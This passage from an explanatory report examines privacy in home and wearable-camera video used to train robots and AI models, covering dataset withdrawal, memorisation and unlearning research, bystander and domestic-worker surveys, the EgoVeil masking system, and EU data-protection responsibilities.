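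These controls slow research and reduce some of the data's scientific value. A programmer without an institution cannot simply download the videos to check a published result. Even approved researchers may not be allowed to print the frame that explains their finding, or to send the footage to a commercial AI service for labelling. The clips that families withhold are also unlikely to be typical. If parents tend to hold back arguments, illness and nudity, the remaining footage will show these less often than they occur at home.

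The main obstacle for robot training is that a company hoping to sell a dishwasher-loading robot needs footage it can use in a product, which a library restricted to academic research cannot supply. The company could still put its own footage behind controls like the library's and make outside users accountable for copies.

### Why withdrawal gets weaker

A contributor might film a kitchen and notice days later that a friend's hospital letter was on the table. If the video is still only on the phone, the contributor can delete it. If the collector has the video but has not used it, the collector can delete the original and any backups. Once the video has been used, the deletion request also has to cover everything made from it.

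Labelling alone produces a large amount of additional data. EgoTools has about 3,600 captions for each hour of video, written by one of Google's Gemini models. SuperMemory-VQA's pipeline also keeps a register describing the people who appear. Deleting a clip leaves private information in the dataset if a caption mentioning a hospital letter is kept. Redacting the video after captioning has the same problem, because a solid mask over the letter doesn't change the existing captions.

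To find a contributor's clips, the collector needs a record of who filmed what. HubEgo-100K gives each contributor a pseudonym that stays the same across all their episodes, and its public catalogue lists the recording date and phone model. This makes it easy to find everything one person supplied, but it also lets a stranger who recognises one clip find the rest.

Publication changes the situation most, because other people then hold copies. Hyak's *Ego4d & Ego-Exo4D Dataset* is a page for users of the University of Washington's computing cluster, which has kept its own copy of Ego4D since April 2024. Keeping a shared copy is ordinary practice, since it saves each student from downloading terabytes of video. But a clip deleted from the original site stays on the cluster until somebody there deletes it too.

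If 50 groups have downloaded a dataset and each has a 90% chance of acting on a deletion request, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and on average five copies remain. A signed agreement can raise each group's chance of complying, and with a list of users the team at least knows whom to contact. A Creative Commons licence makes withdrawal harder, because the publisher cannot revoke it for people who follow its terms. It does not license the privacy rights of the people in the video, but somebody would have to enforce those separately.

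EgoTools participants can ask for their data to be excluded before release. After release, *EgoTools* promises only to handle requests under the consent terms, the licence and its release procedures, which may be all a research group can honestly offer. HubEgo-100K's documentation follows a widely used questionnaire for datasets but omits the question about whether people can later revoke their consent. It gives a general contact address and says that distribution has no fixed end date.

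Visitors are worse off than contributors at every stage. They have no account or contributor number, and may not know which dataset they are in. To find a visitor's clips, the collector might have to search all the footage for that person's face, which means processing sensitive data about someone who wanted to be left out.

### What a trained model remembers

When a model has trained on the hospital letter, deleting the video leaves the model unchanged. Whether this does any harm depends largely on memorisation, which means that the model can reveal a detail it would not know if that particular clip had been left out. Researchers can write this as a difference between two probabilities:

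memorisation = P(model reveals the detail, trained with the clip) − P(model reveals it, trained without the clip)

If a model names the patient on a letter shown in a clip 40% of the time after training with the clip and 1% of the time after training without it, including the clip raised the rate by 39 percentage points. The 1% accounts for lucky guesses, which are common with a surname like Smith. Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers mostly use cheaper tests. In an extraction test, they try to make the model reproduce training material. In a membership test, they only try to determine whether a given clip was in the training set, for example by checking whether the model makes unusually small errors on it.

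Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known extraction test, run on the image generator Stable Diffusion, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each, and looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture. The 175 million generated pictures included near copies of only about 100 training images, some of them photos of real people. Most of the copied images had appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

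Duplication is hard to avoid in video. At 30 frames a second, an envelope that stays on a worktop for ten seconds appears in 300 nearly identical frames. Developers usually reduce this repetition by training on a sample of frames, but they may then use each video in many training examples. EgoTools turned about 60 hours of video into 184,679 examples, roughly 3,000 per hour. It trained its model on each example only once, but the same kitchens appeared in many examples.

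Vision-language models can reveal private text from training images in their answers. In *Extracting Training Data From Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) tested models trained to answer questions about scanned documents. They removed the answer from a training document and asked the question again. The models could sometimes still give the answer, including personal details that had appeared only once in the training set. A model trained on questions about kitchen footage learns in a similar way, so it could also reveal text from a legible letter on the table. This would require the letter to be part of a training question or caption, and most training questions about a kitchen are about objects such as pans.

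Incorrect captions may make models more likely to memorise images. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, and found the strongest memorisation for images with incorrect captions. Software now generates most captions for home footage, and nobody at Hub Labs has audited those in HubEgo-100K. The result may not apply to robot models, which are trained differently.

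A robot model that produces only arm movements cannot reproduce text, but it could still reveal whether a particular household's footage was in its training set if its predicted movements fit that footage unusually well. Many robot models are built on vision-language models, however, and may keep some ability to produce text. The most direct risk comes from models that predict the next frames of a video, a use that Amirian and colleagues suggest for HubEgo-100K. These models produce pictures of rooms, so researchers could test them much as Carlini and colleagues tested image generators.

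Published memorisation tests of models trained on home footage are hard to find. None of the papers that introduced the five datasets in the table reports one. HubEgo-100K's paper includes no model training. The published EgoTools model comes with tests of how well it answers questions about tools.

The closest evidence comes from SAYCam. In *Learning High-level Visual Representations from a Child's Perspective Without Strong Inductive Biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained image generators on 200 hours of video from one child's head camera. When part of an object was hidden, the generators could fill in its rough outline, texture and colour, but struggled with finer detail. This is mildly reassuring about the hospital letter, but Orhan and Lake were measuring what the models had learned about objects in general and did not try to extract particular frames. They also released the trained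 models publicly, although the videos are available only through Databrary. If a model did memorise frames, publishing it would bypass the restriction on the videos.

### Unlearning

The surest way to remove a clip's influence on a model is to retrain the model without that clip. This is feasible for a small project. The EgoTools team trained an existing vision-language model for 1,443 steps on eight graphics processors, so it could return to the starting model and repeat the run. A company with a much larger model would be reluctant to do this for one letter. Tau says it cannot "un-train" its models, which is best read as a statement about cost, since it could retrain them. A regulator can also compel a company to act, as when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the camera company Ring to delete models built on customers' videos.

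A developer can plan ahead by dividing the training data into groups and training a separate model on each, then combining their answers. To remove a clip, the developer retrains only the model whose group contained it. With 20 groups, one request costs about a twentieth of a full retraining. The saving disappears if requests arrive in batches. Fifty requests spread at random would affect, on average:

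20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5 groups

The developer would then have to retrain nearly everything. Each small model is also trained on footage from fewer homes, which is a serious drawback when the footage is collected to capture variety between homes.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A typical method trains it to do worse on the clips to be forgotten and to keep doing well on the rest, by minimising:

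(error on the clips to keep) − λ × (error on the clips to forget)

λ (lambda) sets how strongly the method removes what the model has learned. If λ is too small, the model retains information about the letter. If it is too large, the model may lose the ability to recognise paper. The method also needs the clips or something close to them, so the developer has to keep the unwanted footage until the process is finished.

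Researchers check whether the clips' influence has been removed from a model by comparing it with one retrained without them. Ideally, the two models would perform equally well on ordinary tasks and give the same results on membership and extraction tests. A good check also includes attempts to recover the removed information, because a model can stop outputting information it still contains.

Compressing a language model can restore knowledge it was made to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been made to forget certain texts while staying useful. The models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed them to four bits per parameter, a routine way to fit a model on a smaller computer. Unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding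 erased many of the changes. These were text models, but developers compress robot models for the same reason, so a test of the full-size model may not show what the compressed version in a home robot retains.

The person who asked for the deletion can't run any of these checks without access to the model and a copy of the clip. Even a developer who runs them all can only report that the attacks it tried did not work. Removing a clip before training is much easier, so a waiting period between upload and first use would probably help contributors more than a promise to unlearn. Hub Labs' contributors could then watch their own video and ask for something like the letter to be removed, as Indiana University's participants could.

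## What people at home want hidden, and tools that let them choose

Contributors who watch their own kitchen video before a company uses it may want to hide things that no developer would think to hide, such as a sink full of dirty dishes. They may not care about the address on a parcel. Other people in the same video may want the opposite. Surveys and interviews show how much these preferences vary, and a few researchers have built software designed to apply each person's choices.

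### Why a dinner guest might object

The best-known explanation for this variety is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, people share information in a setting, such as a clinic or a friendship, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next, so it is not simply private or public. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded privacy scholars in law and computer science.

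Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it flows. She calls this condition the transmission principle; examples are "in confidence", "with consent" and "for sale". If a host wears a camera while a friend is over for dinner and sells the video to a company that trains robots, information about the friend flows from the host to the company under the principle "for sale".

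| | At the table | In the training video |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The guest | The guest |
| Sender | The guest | The host |
| Recipient | The host and the other guests | The company, its labellers and its customers |
| Information | How the guest looks, eats and talks | The same, in a lasting recording, plus whatever software can infer from it |
| Transmission principle | Everyone sees everyone else and trusts them to be discreet | The host sells the video |

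Only the subject stays the same. The dinner guest can see everyone else at the table but cannot see a labeller who views the image. The host might overlook this difference and reply that everyone at the table could see the guest anyway. People defend video cameras in public places with the same argument, and Nissenbaum answers that passers-by used to be able to see whoever was looking at them.

Breaking a norm is not automatically wrong, since the new practice may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum would weigh the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. A dinner is supposed to let friends relax, and they may stop coming if they expect a recording. The guest's face is almost useless for training the robot, so the developer should hide it. The choice would be harder if the developer were building a robot to help people stand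 and the guest were an elderly man getting up from a chair, because the movements useful for training would also be a sign of his health.

Home images also expose two difficulties in the theory. First, if a company stored the host's videos as a backup and later trained on them, the five features could all stay the same, although many people would feel that something important had changed. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory needs a sixth feature, how the information is used.

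The other difficulty is that the theory starts by favouring established norms, and hardly any exist for filming dinner to train a robot. Nissenbaum accepts that some new practices have no useful precedent, and that established norms may suit whoever has power. In a home, the person who bought the camera often has that power.

### People who wear cameras and people who visit

In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) asked 36 students at Indiana University to wear a phone around their necks for a week. The phone took a photo every five minutes between 8am and 10pm. The students could pause it, or delete everything from the last 15, 30 or 60 minutes. At the end of each day they looked through their photos and marked the ones they would not want to show to friends and family, to acquaintances or to everyone.

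Some students preferred to stop the camera in the moment because reviewing everything later was a chore. They had at most 168 photos a day to review, while one minute of ordinary video contains 1,800 frames. A photo's sensitivity depended on a combination of the time, the place, and the objects and people in it, which is roughly what contextual integrity would predict.

The students also worried about bystanders, although they reported almost no objections. Each phone hung from a bright red lanyard with a sticker that read "photography in progress". The students carried cards that told bystanders how to get their picture removed without involving the wearer, but nobody contacted the researchers. Bystanders may not have minded, or may have found it too much trouble to write to a university about one photo.

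For *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes* (2019), Yao, Basdeo and colleagues asked 18 people in focus groups to discuss devices in homes where they were not the owner or main user, and to sketch protections they would like. Their concerns included where the data would go. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, a review of later research, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that visitors are often more concerned about video in other people's homes than in their own. How much data visitors are willing to share depends partly on how much they trust the device's owner.

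Trust in the owner is a poor guide when the video leaves the house, because a guest may rightly trust a friend to be discreet but know nothing about the company that buys the footage.

### When the camera belongs to an employer

A nanny works in somebody else's home, so it is unclear which norms apply. Bernd et al. (2019) raised this question when they planned a series of studies of nannies, carers and cleaners. They noted that device makers design privacy controls for the devices' users, whose knowledge and expectations differ from those of the people being recorded. He and colleagues report that later research by Bernd et al. found that nannies often had little control over the cameras around them.

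He and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies, for an average of 74 minutes each. All of them regularly encountered cameras or speakers with AI features in their employers' homes and had such devices in their own. All were concerned about their employers' cameras. One had worked in a house with a camera in her bedroom. Another described a camera that detected crying and turned to face her while she was holding the baby. "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself," she said.

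The same worker found a previous employee's data in a smart speaker and wondered what it would keep about her. Several workers wanted employers to delete recordings when a job ended, but contracts rarely specified what the employer collected or for how long. Some contracts mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", which could cover a camera that analyses behaviour.

Most of these workers could not easily refuse. Some had found their jobs through agencies, which they said usually took the employer's side and offered no privacy training. Several migrant workers feared losing the job, their visa or future placements if they objected. He et al. conclude that the workers' consent was largely nominal.

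The workers did not reject cameras altogether. Several valued video as evidence in a dispute, and one persuaded an employer to move a camera from a bedroom to the living room. In their own homes, some put up warning stickers for visitors or turned off facial recognition because of their experiences at work. These are the workers' own accounts, since He and colleagues did not interview employers or inspect the devices.

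Training robots on video from homes would make the workers' position more awkward because a cleaner, unlike a guest who happens to be in the video, is often the person doing the chore that the robot has to learn. Blurring her face would still leave her skilled movements in the video, and her employer might be the one paid for them.

### What blind photographers choose

*Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, published in April 2026, reports that in earlier interviews, blind people who photograph things to get help wanted more control than automatic filters gave them. For the study, researchers described 20 sensitive images aloud to 20 blind or visually impaired people aged 20 to 31. Participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing each image with family, friends and strangers, first unaltered and then with the sensitive part hidden in the way they preferred.

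Comfort depended on the combination of what an image showed and who would see it, so a single "private" label could not express people's preferences. On a scale of 1 to 7, the median comfort rating for showing identity information, such as a bank card, was 4 for family and 1.75 for friends. For pictures of intimate moments, it was 1 for family and 3.75 for friends.

Hiding the sensitive part made participants more comfortable showing every kind of image to every audience. For private areas of a home, such as a messy corner with underwear in view, the median comfort rating rose from 2.5 to 6.75 for family and from 1 to 4 for strangers. Even with the sensitive part hidden, participants were only moderately willing to let strangers see the images, and strangers would include the people who label them for AI training.

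Participants preferred blurring for identity information, which is a problem for developers because software can often restore text under a narrow blur. They gave blurring a median of 7, solid masking 2.5 and pixelation 2, although only the difference between blurring and pixelation was statistically significant. The researchers had compared blurring to a voice on a bad phone line whose words nobody can make out, which fits a wide blur but not always a narrow one. People can choose how a picture should look, but they need accurate information about what each method protects.

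### Which objects bother people

In *More than Meets the Eye*, Akcay and colleagues tested how individual objects in a picture affect people's willingness to share it. They generated images of a person, a sheet of paper or a screen in a café or an office, then added other items one or two at a time. They analysed 92 people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how comfortable they would be sharing each image online.

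| Main subject | Alone | With one added item |
|---|---|---|
| A face | 3.13 | Medicine 1.65; another face 2.61; landmark 2.96; tattoo 2.99 |
| A sheet of paper | 2.40 | Signature 1.38; address 1.39; full name 2.12 |

Medicine affected the rating so strongly that the second item made no difference in about two-thirds of the pairings that included medicine.

Landmarks hardly bothered people, although they can help software find a home. Combinations sometimes worried them more. Of the 50 people who rated a face with both a landmark and a tattoo, 28% were less comfortable than with either one alone. Preferences like these are a good guide to what embarrasses or alarms people, but a developer who relied on them alone would probably leave identifying details visible, such as a church tower seen through a window.

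The sample was small and unusually well educated (26% held doctorates), and none of the pictures showed a home. The setting clearly mattered, however, as people were 0.81 points less comfortable sharing a face in the office than in the café.

### Objecting to the camera or to the training

In a much larger survey, France's data protection authority, CNIL, questioned a representative sample of 2,128 French adults online between 22 and 29 January 2026. Of these, 67% thought smart glasses posed a risk to privacy. Their concerns included consent, misuse such as deepfakes, and what happens to the data.

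This is good evidence that most people in France are wary of the glasses, but it does not show how many would object to AI training, because the published results do not separate training from other uses. The other studies do not measure objections to training either. Their questions were about showing pictures to friends or strangers, posting them online, or being monitored by an employer.

People may object less, or more, to AI training on images of them or their homes than to the recording itself. Someone embarrassed by a messy kitchen may care only about what acquaintances think, and may not mind a model processing the picture. Someone else may be happy to appear in a friend's holiday video but refuse to help a company build a product, especially if their data's effect on the model is hard to undo.

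A useful survey would ask separately about consent to recording, human viewing, AI training and sharing the footage, since some of the Roomba testers accepted their images being used to train AI but not the way contractors handled them. It would also ask visitors the same questions.

### How EgoVeil learns a wearer's choices

*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that learns what an individual wearer of smart glasses wants to hide. Wang and Zhang first asked ten people to each record at least 30 one-minute clips with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The clips totalled about 6.1 hours and showed everyday activities such as cooking, shopping and travelling. The wearers then marked what they wanted hidden in still frames from their own clips and explained why, which produced over 12,000 labelled regions.

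Shipping labels show why a fixed list would not have worked. Three of the wearers wanted the labels hidden because they included a name and home address, while two others thought unopened parcels were fine to share. A detector that applied the same rule to everyone would either expose the first group's details or annoy the second group by hiding labels they were willing to share.

The same person could also treat similar objects differently. Wearers did not mind a blank computer screen but hid one that showed emails or a private conversation. One wearer wanted their hands hidden while cracking their knuckles, which they considered a bad habit. No list of private objects includes hands, and a robot developer would be especially reluctant to lose footage of them.

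Wang and Zhang designed EgoVeil to handle a shipping label, or anything else in view, in five steps:

1. **Segment.** Software divides the frame into regions, about 16 on average, and numbers them.
2. **Describe.** A vision-language model describes each region without knowing what the wearer likes to hide. For the label, it might record "shipping label", "partially readable", "recipient name, home address" and "package near a home entrance".
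3. **Retrieve.** The system compares this description with the wearer's earlier decisions and retrieves up to three that are similar enough, such as a choice to hide an addressed envelope.
4. **Decide.** A language model gives one score to hiding the region (Mask) and another to leaving it visible (Keep). If the scores are far enough apart, the higher one wins. If they are too close, the system shows the region to the wearer (Ask).
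5. **Remember.** The wearer's answer goes into the memory for next time. If it contradicts an earlier answer, the system stops using the earlier one.

The fourth step depends on the gap between the two scores:

gap = |score for Mask − score for Keep|

The language model learned to score actions from the choices of other wearers. Its training assumes that a wearer picks the higher-scoring of two actions with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The system asks the wearer when the gap is below a threshold the developer sets. A higher threshold means more questions and fewer automatic mistakes.

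In video, the system tracks each region across frames and repeats the decision every two seconds. If a phone switches from a map to a private message, the message could therefore stay visible for up to 60 frames.

### How well it worked

Wang and Zhang tested the system on each wearer in turn, after training the language model on the other nine. The memory started empty. As the system worked through the clips in order, it received all of the wearer's decisions from earlier clips but none from the current one.

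EgoVeil hid 84.42% of the regions that wearers wanted hidden (its recall for Mask), leaving nearly one in six visible. Its precision was 58.01%, so about four in ten of the regions it hid were ones the wearer wanted visible. Its balanced accuracy was 91.93%. This is the average of its recall and the share of regions wearers wanted visible that it left alone, so that share must have been about 99.4%.

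The wearer's own history accounted for most of the difference. In a controlled comparison, Wang and Zhang tested the system only on the last fifth of each wearer's clips and varied how much of the earlier history it could use.

| | No history | All earlier clips |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.57% | 95.75% |
| Recall for Mask | 25.10% | 92.22% |
| Precision for Mask | 3.73% | 39.86% |

Without any history, the system did little better than chance (50%). Training on other people's choices was a weak substitute, raising balanced accuracy in the main test from 74.59% to only 76.17% when the system had no memory of the wearer. These results strongly support personalisation, but ten people are too few to show how well it would work for everyone.

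Building that history took wearers a lot of work. The earlier clips came to about 29 minutes of video per wearer, or some 1,600 still frames, although wearers could skip frames that showed nothing new. Few people would do this much work for a pair of glasses, so the system's questions have to be selected carefully.

Wang and Zhang tested how well the system chose its questions, without involving the wearers again. They took the 5% of the system's decisions with the smallest gap between the two scores and compared them with what the wearers had marked. The automatic decision would have been wrong in 39.64% of these cases, compared with 15.94% of cases picked at random. The system would therefore have asked about decisions that were more likely to be wrong, but about six in ten questions would only have confirmed its decision.

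The random error rate is also more than ten times the error rate that the main results imply, which is roughly 1% of regions. One possible reason is that Wang and Zhang did not add the wearers' answers to the memory during this test.

Even a rate of 5% would produce many questions over a whole video. The system makes a decision about each of 16 regions every two seconds, or about 480 decisions a minute, and 5% of those is 24 questions. Many would concern the same object, so a practical version could combine them, but somebody who cooks for an hour might still face a long list afterwards. Wang and Zhang did not measure how many questions people would tolerate.

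Hiding the chosen regions made the video only modestly less useful to an assistant. On 150 questions about the clips, such as where the wearer had left a phone, one model's accuracy fell from 49% to 43% and another's from 55% to 52%. Nobody has tested how the same masks would affect a robot's training.

### Whose wishes the memory holds

EgoVeil counts a decision as correct when it matches what the wearer wanted. If the wearer is hosting a dinner and is happy to show a guest's face, the correct decision is Keep, and the system's memory will help it repeat that decision at the next dinner. The system could reach 100% accuracy and still expose every visitor who would have preferred to stay hidden. Better personalisation makes the system's decisions match the host's wishes more closely, so it does not solve this problem.

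The memory also doesn't record whether the video is going to the wearer's own assistant, a friend or a training company, although it does record what a region shows and the scene around it. In the terms of contextual integrity, it covers the type of information well but leaves out the recipient, the transmission principle and the use. Somebody might keep a pill bottle visible so that an assistant can remind them where it is, and be horrified to find it in a dataset. A separate memory for each purpose would help, but people would have to answer more questions.

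The memory is itself sensitive because it lists what a person most wants to hide, often with reasons. Wang and Zhang run the models locally, but their system is too slow for live use on glasses. They mention help from cloud servers as one option, but this could mean sending out the images the wearer wants masked.

### Tools for everybody else

Some tools give bystanders a choice of their own. They differ mainly in what happens to somebody who does nothing.

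| Tool | What the bystander has to do | If the bystander does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A pause or delete button on the camera | Notice the camera and ask the wearer to use it | Stays in the picture |
| The cards in the Indiana study | Contact the researchers afterwards | Stays in the picture |
| BLINDSPOT's privacy signals | Know the system exists and signal a choice | May stay in the picture |
| A guest mode, as He and colleagues propose | Nothing, if the owner turns it on | Depends on the owner |
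| Hiding people until they consent | Agree before their image becomes visible | Stays hidden |

He and colleagues suggest that a guest mode could restrict recording, turn off AI analysis or keep recordings for less time while visitors are in the house. They also want domestic workers to be able to see whether these features are on without the owner's app, and to request deletion of data about themselves. In *How to Respect Bystanders' Privacy in Smart Homes* (2024), ten people developed ways to tell guests about devices and to respect guests' preferences along with the owner's.

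The approach in the last row reverses the usual default. Wang and Zhang cite a 2026 protocol by Khawaja and colleagues for "consent-based restoration", which would make a bystander visible again only after that person agrees. A child, or a visitor who has never heard of the system, would not have to do anything to stay hidden. The drawback is that the system must keep the original image, or enough information to rebuild it.

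Opting out also takes more work as cameras spread. A cleaner with ten clients, each with a robot vacuum, a fixed camera and a pair of smart glasses, would have to opt out of 30 devices, possibly from a dozen companies, and do so again whenever a client bought a new one. CNIL puts more of the burden on wearers, advising them to tell people nearby when they use the glasses and to turn off functions they no longer need.

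Asking people directly is not always fair either. A guest who refuses in front of the other guests may seem rude, and a nanny who refuses may lose her job. An answer means more when people can refuse without consequences, which is hard to arrange among dinner guests and even harder at work.

For robot training, it would be simpler to let personal choices add protection but never remove it. The software would hide every face by default and use something like EgoVeil to find what else the wearer wants hidden. A wearer could ask it to cover a shipping label or a messy sink, but could not make a guest's face visible. Only the guest could do that, and people collecting training videos would usually have no reason to ask.

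## Who is legally responsible

Suppose a host wearing smart glasses at dinner asks the built-in assistant how long a roast should rest. The picture the glasses send also shows a guest across the table. The company behind the assistant stores the picture, a labeller labels the plates in it, and a model trains on it.

Under EU law, the company that decides to train on the picture has the most responsibility to the guest. The host may have none under data protection law, although other laws can still apply. In the United States, responsibility depends largely on which state the guest lives in and whether the company analysed the guest's face.

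### The host

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers a picture of a guest in someone's home if somebody could identify the guest from it, even if nobody at the company using the picture knows the guest's name. Most duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. One picture can have several controllers.

The household exemption frees people from the GDPR when they use data for purely personal or household purposes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed the exemption in its *Statement on Smart glasses* of 13 October 2026. Under the statement, the exemption covers a wearer who shares a video only with a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses for translation in a private setting. Asking the glasses about a roast at home is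 probably similar enough to be covered. Wearers lose the exemption if they post the video on a public account or use the glasses for work or politics.

A host who sells a video of a dinner guest to a robot company would almost certainly lose the GDPR's household exemption, which applies only outside a professional or commercial context. The host would then be a data controller, and would have to tell the guest about the sale and have a legal ground for it. The European Data Protection Board does not discuss paid filming, but the same reasoning would apply to people in the EU who film their own chores for money. They may not realise that a flatmate who walks into the shot could hold them responsible as well as the company.

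The EDPB wants authorities to read the household exemption narrowly, and cites a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose family had been attacked several times, put up a camera that recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. After somebody broke one of his windows, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged its legality. The court held that the exemption did not cover a camera that filmed even part of a public space. It added that Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and property could still count in his favour. A homeowner without the exemption may therefore be able to keep filming, but has to follow the GDPR.

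A camera pointed across a dining table films only the home, so the *Ryneš* judgment does not take away the host's household exemption. Glasses that the host keeps on while answering the front door are closer to the camera in *Ryneš*, which also filmed public space.

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in a report on Meta's glasses, dated 10 September 2026, that both wearers and Meta must get permission from bystanders, according to PPC Land. This requirement probably matters most in public places, where the household exemption is weakest.

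An exempt host can still break other laws. CNIL warns that in France, recording someone's image in a private place without their consent can lead to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. French law presumes consent if people knew about the recording and could have objected but did not, so a court would consider whether the guest had noticed the camera.

### The maker and the AI provider

The host's exemption does not cover companies that supply the technology. A firm that only makes the frames and never receives a picture may not be a controller, because it decides nothing about the guest's data. It may still have obligations to buyers. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban in November 2026 for allegedly not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

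The EDPB treats an AI provider as a controller when the provider analyses a picture to answer the wearer's question. The EDPB's example is a picture that shows other people.

A controller must tell the guest what it does with their data, and the EDPB concluded that controllers should not rely on wearers to do this. Google's rule that wearers must not record people without permission would therefore not fulfil Google's own duty to inform guests.

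A company cannot easily inform a guest it has no contact with. The EDPB considers privacy notices insufficient and suggests clearer lights, sounds, spoken commands, phone alerts and frames that are easier to recognise. According to Soares, the German organisation HateAid found that 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal.

The company also needs a legal ground for training on the picture. Consent is one option, but the EDPB thinks companies would struggle to get valid consent from people they have no relationship with. Asking after the recording would be too late, according to passages quoted in SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026).

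The main alternative is legitimate interest, which requires that the company have a lawful interest, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the guest's interests and rights not outweigh it. The EDPB does not rule this out for AI training. But it expects the last condition to be "particularly difficult to demonstrate", partly because bystanders would not expect such use (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). An earlier EDPB opinion on AI models (2024) also gave weight to what people can reasonably expect.

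Necessity could also be a problem for the company. In the *HABIT* experiments, blurring faces did not noticeably worsen the robots' performance, so a company training a similar robot would struggle to explain why it needed the guest's face.

Answering a question about a roast and training a model are also different purposes. The EDPB notes in its press release that a company that reuses the picture must make sure the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the setting, the sensitivity of the data, the likely effects on the person and any safeguards.

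Data protection authorities from the G7 countries raised the same issue in a compendium that CNIL published in June 2026. They observed that the recordings were not collected mainly to improve AI models, so companies need to check that they have the right legal grounds for that use. They also acknowledged that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. According to the compendium, some jurisdictions prohibit keeping data "just in case" it is useful later, which is a problem for developers who want to keep the original footage.

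Neither document is binding. The compendium summarises existing positions, some from 2014. The EDPB calls its statement "preliminary reflections" and does not name any manufacturer in it. Still, the authorities that make up the EDPB also enforce the GDPR, so the statement is a good guide to how they would treat a complaint from the guest.

A guest who appears in a picture can ask the company for a copy, ask it to delete the picture, or object to its use in AI training. But people first have to find out that somebody filmed them, as HateAid's Anna-Lena von Hodenberg told Soares.

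The EU is considering changes to these rules. The European Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training. In October 2026, the member states' governments backed a version without that right, which would keep the current rule that a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. They also support explicitly naming legitimate interest as a possible ground for AI training. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this version would reduce people's control over their data. Under this version, the guest's right to object would stay the same, but the company would probably find it easier to justify the training.

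### The labelling firm

A labelling firm that only follows the provider's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties than a controller. It must keep the pictures secure, bind its staff to confidentiality and get the provider's permission before passing work to another firm. If it breaks these rules and the guest is harmed, the guest can claim compensation directly from the labelling firm. If the firm uses the pictures for its own purposes, such as training its own model, it becomes a controller for that use.

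The provider remains responsible for choosing a reliable firm. A leak like the one from the Roomba tests could therefore make both companies liable.

A labeller who looks at the guest because the task requires it breaks none of these rules. Whether the viewing is lawful depends mainly on the provider, which needs a legal ground for it and safeguards for sending the picture outside the EU. A guest who objects to a stranger seeing the picture would therefore have to complain to the provider.

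### When a redacted picture becomes anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. To decide whether a picture is anonymous, an authority considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology. A remote possibility of identification does not make a picture personal data, but removing the person's name is not enough to make it anonymous.

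Even if the provider covers the guest's face with a solid mask, it still knows whose glasses took the picture and when, and it may have kept the original. The masked picture is therefore still personal data for the provider.

A masked picture may not be personal data for an outsider who receives nothing else. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy under code numbers instead of names. It held that such data can be personal for the organisation that knows who is behind each code, but not necessarily for a recipient with no realistic way to find out. The organisation that collected the data must still tell the people concerned who will receive it.

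A company that buys home footage would find it hard to argue that it can't identify the people in a picture if it had other videos of the same household to compare it with. Better technology can also make people identifiable, so a picture that was anonymous in 2020 may no longer be.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion applies a similar test to trained models. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, through a deliberate attack or ordinary use, is insignificant. If a developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority can order corrections or, in serious cases, order the developer to erase the model.

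Redaction is still useful when the result is not anonymous, but it fulfils some duties much better than others.

| The company's duty | What hiding the guest's face achieves |
|---|---|
| Use no more personal data than necessary | A lot, for whatever the software finds and hides |
| Keep the data secure | Limits the harm from a leak, but the company must still protect any originals |
| Have a legal ground | Helps in the balancing test for legitimate interest, but does not replace a ground for collecting or redacting the picture |
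| Reuse data only for a compatible purpose | Counts as a safeguard, but does not make the purposes compatible |
| Tell the guest | Nothing |
| Answer the guest's requests | Nothing while the company keeps the original; afterwards, the guest may have to supply details so that the company can find the picture |

Redaction on the device has a legal advantage. When the glasses hide the face before uploading the picture, the company has no original on its servers to protect or search, but something else in the picture could still identify the guest.

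### The Ring order

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, and its most relevant case concerns Ring, Amazon's home camera company.

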